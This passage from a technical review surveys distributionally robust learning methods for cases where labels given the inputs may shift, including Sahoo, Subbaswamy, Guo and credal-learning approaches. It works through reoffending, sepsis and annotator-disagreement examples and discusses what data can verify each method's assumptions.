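$$\frac1\Gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X=x]+\Big(1-\frac1\Gamma\Big)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(\Gamma+1)}\big(\ell\mid X=x\big),$$

where the last term is the average of the worst $1/(\Gamma+1)$ of the losses that $x$ can have. In the reoffending example, $\Gamma=1.4$ is just enough to cover the minority, whose reoffending rate for fraud is 1.4 times the overall rate. The formula gives 0.42 for theft and 0.28 for fraud, so for people with the minority's mix of offences the limit is 0.35, slightly above their true 0.33.

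Because this adversary works inside each input, the difficulty with single labels largely disappears. The training objective contains only the losses of individual examples:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac1\Gamma\,\ell+\big(1-\tfrac1\Gamma\big)\,a(X)+\big(\Gamma-\tfrac1\Gamma\big)\big(\ell-a(X)\big)_+\Big].$$

The function $a$ gives each input its own threshold, and Sahoo and colleagues train one neural network for the prediction and another for $a$. If the prediction can take its best value at each input, the solution is the same for every target input distribution that shares the sample's support. A linear model usually can't do this, and the modeller then has to weight the objective by the density ratio of the inputs, which requires knowing the target population.

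A small example from the paper shows why it matters where the adversary's limit applies. An input is 0 in a quarter of cases and 1 in the rest. The outcome is $\pm4$ at input 0 and $\pm10$ at input 1, and the positive value has a chance of two thirds in the sample. With squared loss and $\Gamma=1.5$, the paper's formulas give these predictions:

| Input | Ordinary training | Limit on labels at each input | Limit on input-label pairs |
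|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 0 | 1.00 |

At $\Gamma=1.5$, positive and negative outcomes may be equally common in the target, so zero is the cautious prediction for both inputs. An adversary that reweights whole input-label pairs within the same limits puts its high weights on input 1, where the errors are larger. The prediction for input 0 never changes, and the order of the two predictions reverses.

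In one of two larger tests, Sahoo and colleagues used data on 19,571 intensive-care patients to predict length of stay. They resampled the training data so that the chance of selection depended on length of stay. As $\Gamma$ rose, the loss on the biased data increased and the loss on the original population fell. The version that limits pairs improved only modestly. They created the bias themselves, though, and it acted directly on the label, as the method assumes.

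The other test used a real difference between two American surveys from 2021. The training data were 1.1 million responses to an online survey with a response rate of 2% to 10%, and the target was a telephone survey of 423,807 people with a response rate of 44%. The models predicted a score for anxiety and depression from 44 recorded variables. Raising $\Gamma$ lowered the loss on the telephone survey until $\Gamma$ became too large and the loss rose again. This also happened with the version that already corrected for differences in the inputs, which suggests that people with the same recorded characteristics gave different answers in the two surveys. Some of the difference may come from measurement, because the telephone survey did not include the questions behind the score in 2021 and the researchers imputed it with a conversion formula fitted to 2018 data.

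### One part of the process may change

Sometimes a modeller knows which part of the process is likely to change. The estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues suits this situation. Write $F$ for the variables they hold fixed (their $Z$), $W$ for those that may shift given $F$, and $V$ for the rest. The joint distribution factors as

$$P(F)\,P(W\mid F)\,P(V\mid W,F),$$

and the adversary may change only the middle factor. If $F$ contains the label, such a shift usually changes the labels given the inputs.

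The sepsis study is an example of this. Suppose 2% of emergency patients have sepsis, and doctors order a certain blood test for half of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Then 9.3% of the tested patients have sepsis. If doctors at another hospital order the test for 22% of patients without sepsis, with everything else the same, only 4.4% of the tested patients there have it. Sepsis is equally common at both hospitals, but a test order is weaker evidence of it at the second. These numbers are invented, but the overall ordering rates they produce, 10.8% and 22.6%, are close to the actual rates at the two hospitals in the study.

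In the real data, the worst subpopulations were those in which test orders were weakly correlated with sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, although even doubling the ordering rate lowered its accuracy only a little. On the same subpopulations, the model outperformed qSOFA, a simple warning score that doctors already use. A second model, trained to be stable when ordering habits change, was significantly more accurate than the original on subpopulations of 10% or less.

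An adversary that could reweight all inputs would have tested a different kind of shift. In their data, it changed the age distribution substantially, while the restricted adversary left it unchanged. The restriction also limits the guarantee. If the second hospital used a different laboratory, so that the same patients had different test results, $P(V\mid W,F)$ would change and the worst case would no longer be a bound.

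### Labels from several known sources

If labelled data come from several hospitals or regions, the sources themselves show how much labels can differ. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, study a target population with inputs but no labels. They assume that its labels given the inputs follow a mixture of the sources' label distributions:

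$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\gamma}\;\sum_{l}\gamma_l\;\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q_X}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P^{(l)}_{Y\mid X}}\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big].$$

The weights $\gamma_l$ are non-negative and sum to one, so the maximum is the loss under whichever single source is worst for the model. Ordinary group DRO mixes the sources' inputs along with their labels, and it coincides with the conditional version if every source has the same input distribution as the target. In a simulation with two sources and a shift in the inputs, the conditional version had a lower worst-case loss than group DRO and ERM for every mix of the sources, but the comparison favours the conditional version because it used the criterion that this method minimizes.

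The mixture assumption is strong because it requires the same weights for every input. Suppose that a model's error rates on two equally common kinds of patient are 0.1 and 0.5 under hospital A's labels, and 0.5 and 0.1 under hospital B's. Every mixture of the two hospitals' labels gives an average error rate of 0.3. Now suppose that a third hospital's labels follow B's distribution for the first kind of patient and A's for the second. The model's error rate there would be 0.5, and the set of mixtures does not include this hospital.

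Guo and colleagues prove fast convergence for the trained model, but they find that its estimated coefficients often do not follow a normal distribution in large samples. This can happen when the sources are so similar that the worst one is hard to identify, or when a single source gets all the weight. Standard confidence intervals then fail, so they propose a replacement based on repeated random perturbations.

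### Unlabelled target inputs and a tolerance for label changes

*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (September 2026) needs only one labelled source. Its uncertainty set contains the distributions that are close to both the training distribution and a second reference distribution, which combines the target's inputs with the training labels given those inputs. The true target has the same inputs as this second reference, so the two can differ only in the labels given the inputs. The radius around the second reference therefore limits how much those labels can change, on average over the target's inputs.

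In the reoffending example, the minority's Kullback-Leibler divergence from this reference point is about 0.0165, so a smaller radius would leave the minority outside the set. If the target has labels that never occur with the same inputs in training, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite and no radius is large enough. But the squared Hellinger distance, the paper's alternative, stays finite.

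The unlabelled inputs help rule out implausible shifts, but they contain no information about the new labels. The paper assumes that the target lies within both radii, and says the target sample cannot verify this. Its practical regression estimator converges to the relationship between inputs and labels in the training population, which is right for the target only if the relationship is the same there. Its experiment, on pictures of clothing, tests stability when the target inputs are corrupted, which is a separate problem from changed labels.

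### When labellers disagree

To allow for a change of annotators, *Structured Credal Learning* uses a list of plausible input distributions and a list of plausible annotators. Each combination of an input distribution and an annotator gives a joint distribution over inputs and labels, and the uncertainty set contains all mixtures of these joint distributions. The worst case always occurs at one of them, so training reduces to group DRO with one group per combination.

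The paper measures the size of the set by $D$, the largest total variation distance between any two of its members, and proves that

$$\max\{\eta_X,\eta_Y\}\;\le\;D\;\le\;\eta_X+\min\{\eta_Y,\,(1-\eta_X)\,\bar\eta_Y\}.$$

Here $\eta_X$ is the largest distance between two input distributions on the list. The quantity $\eta_Y$ is the largest average disagreement between labellers under any listed input distribution, and $\bar\eta_Y$ is their largest disagreement at any single input. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a model's expected loss differs by at most $D$ between two members of the set.

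Suppose two radiologists disagree on 2% of routine scans and 40% of ambiguous ones. At a hospital where 5% of scans are ambiguous, they disagree on 3.9% of all scans. At a hospital where half are ambiguous, they disagree on 21%. The radiologists label scans the same way at both hospitals, so the shift in inputs alone makes the choice of radiologist matter for more than five times as large a share of scans. The paper calls this the "gating effect". The bounds put $D$ between 0.45 and 0.66, and its exact value is 0.48.

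### How often do labels change in practice?

When a model's loss differs between a training population $P$ and a new population $Q$, the difference splits into two parts. Write $\mu_P(x)$ and $\mu_Q(x)$ for the conditional risks in the two populations:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_Q(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\mu_P(X)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_P(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\mu_P(X)]}_{\text{different inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_Q(X)-\mu_P(X)]}_{\text{different labels given inputs}}.$$

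For the minority in the reoffending example, the total is $0.33-0.25=0.08$, and all of it belongs to the second part. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses a finer split, with a separate part for inputs that are rare or absent in one of the populations, because nobody can compare the two conditional risks there.

For tabular data about people, the available evidence goes against the assumption that the labels given the inputs stay fixed. Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five tabular data sets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in the labels given the inputs were the most common kind of shift. This is plausible because a table with a few dozen columns leaves out much of what affects a person's income or health. But five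 data sets are a small sample, and the result is weak evidence about images or text that annotators label from the input alone.

We can't tell from a drop in performance alone which kind of shift caused it. Sahoo and colleagues cite a commercial sepsis model, used at hundreds of American hospitals, whose AUC was 0.73 according to its developer and 0.63 in an outside evaluation at Michigan Medicine. (The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) A later analysis pointed to differences in how sepsis presents and in patients' other illnesses. A difference in other illnesses is an input shift if the model's inputs include them, while a difference in how sepsis presents changes the labels given the inputs.

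In the satellite-image study by Li and colleagues, the estimated worst-case loss rose sharply once the mix of land-use categories could change within each place and year. A reassuring worst case over places and years therefore depends heavily on the assumption that this mix stays fixed, though the result does not show that such changes happen.

### What data can settle

Labelled data from a single population cannot be used to estimate $\delta$ or $\Gamma$. In a second world, every thief would have a 30% chance of reoffending and every fraudster a 20% chance, whatever their income. Records of offences and outcomes would look the same as in the first world, but the minority's error rate would be 0.25 instead of 0.33. The records set only a trivial limit on $\delta$, because a hidden variable could in principle determine every outcome, which would make $\delta$ as large as 0.8 for fraud.

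Unlabelled inputs from the target show whether the inputs have shifted and whether the training data cover them. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive-care unit, whose events may never occur in data from an emergency department. Each method in this table needs something that such inputs cannot supply:

| Method | What the modeller has to supply | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
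| Duchi and colleagues | $\delta$ | Records of the hidden variable |
| Sahoo and colleagues | $\Gamma$ | Labels from the target population |
| Subbaswamy and colleagues | The part of the process that may change | Labelled data from a second site |
| Guo and colleagues | Several labelled sources | Labels from the target population |
| *Domain Adaptation with Target Information* | Two radii | Labels from the target population |
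| *Structured Credal Learning* | Lists of input distributions and labellers | Repeated labelling of the same items |

Disagreement between annotators is the easiest of these to measure. If the input distribution is fixed, $D$ equals the highest rate of disagreement between any two annotators, which a developer can estimate by having them all label the same items. The estimate covers only those annotators, not any hired later.

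A modeller can get a rough scale for $\delta$ by leaving out a recorded variable, refitting the conditional risk, and seeing how much it changes. If dropping age changes the risk by at most 0.05, a $\delta$ of 0.05 protects against a hidden variable about as influential as age. The modeller still has to judge whether the hidden variable is that weak.

A small labelled sample from the group or place in question is more informative. In the reoffending example, about 130 people from the minority would give a 95% interval of 0.08 on either side of an error rate of 0.33, just enough to distinguish it from the average of 0.25. Distinguishing it from the marginal worst case of 0.30 would take about 940 people.
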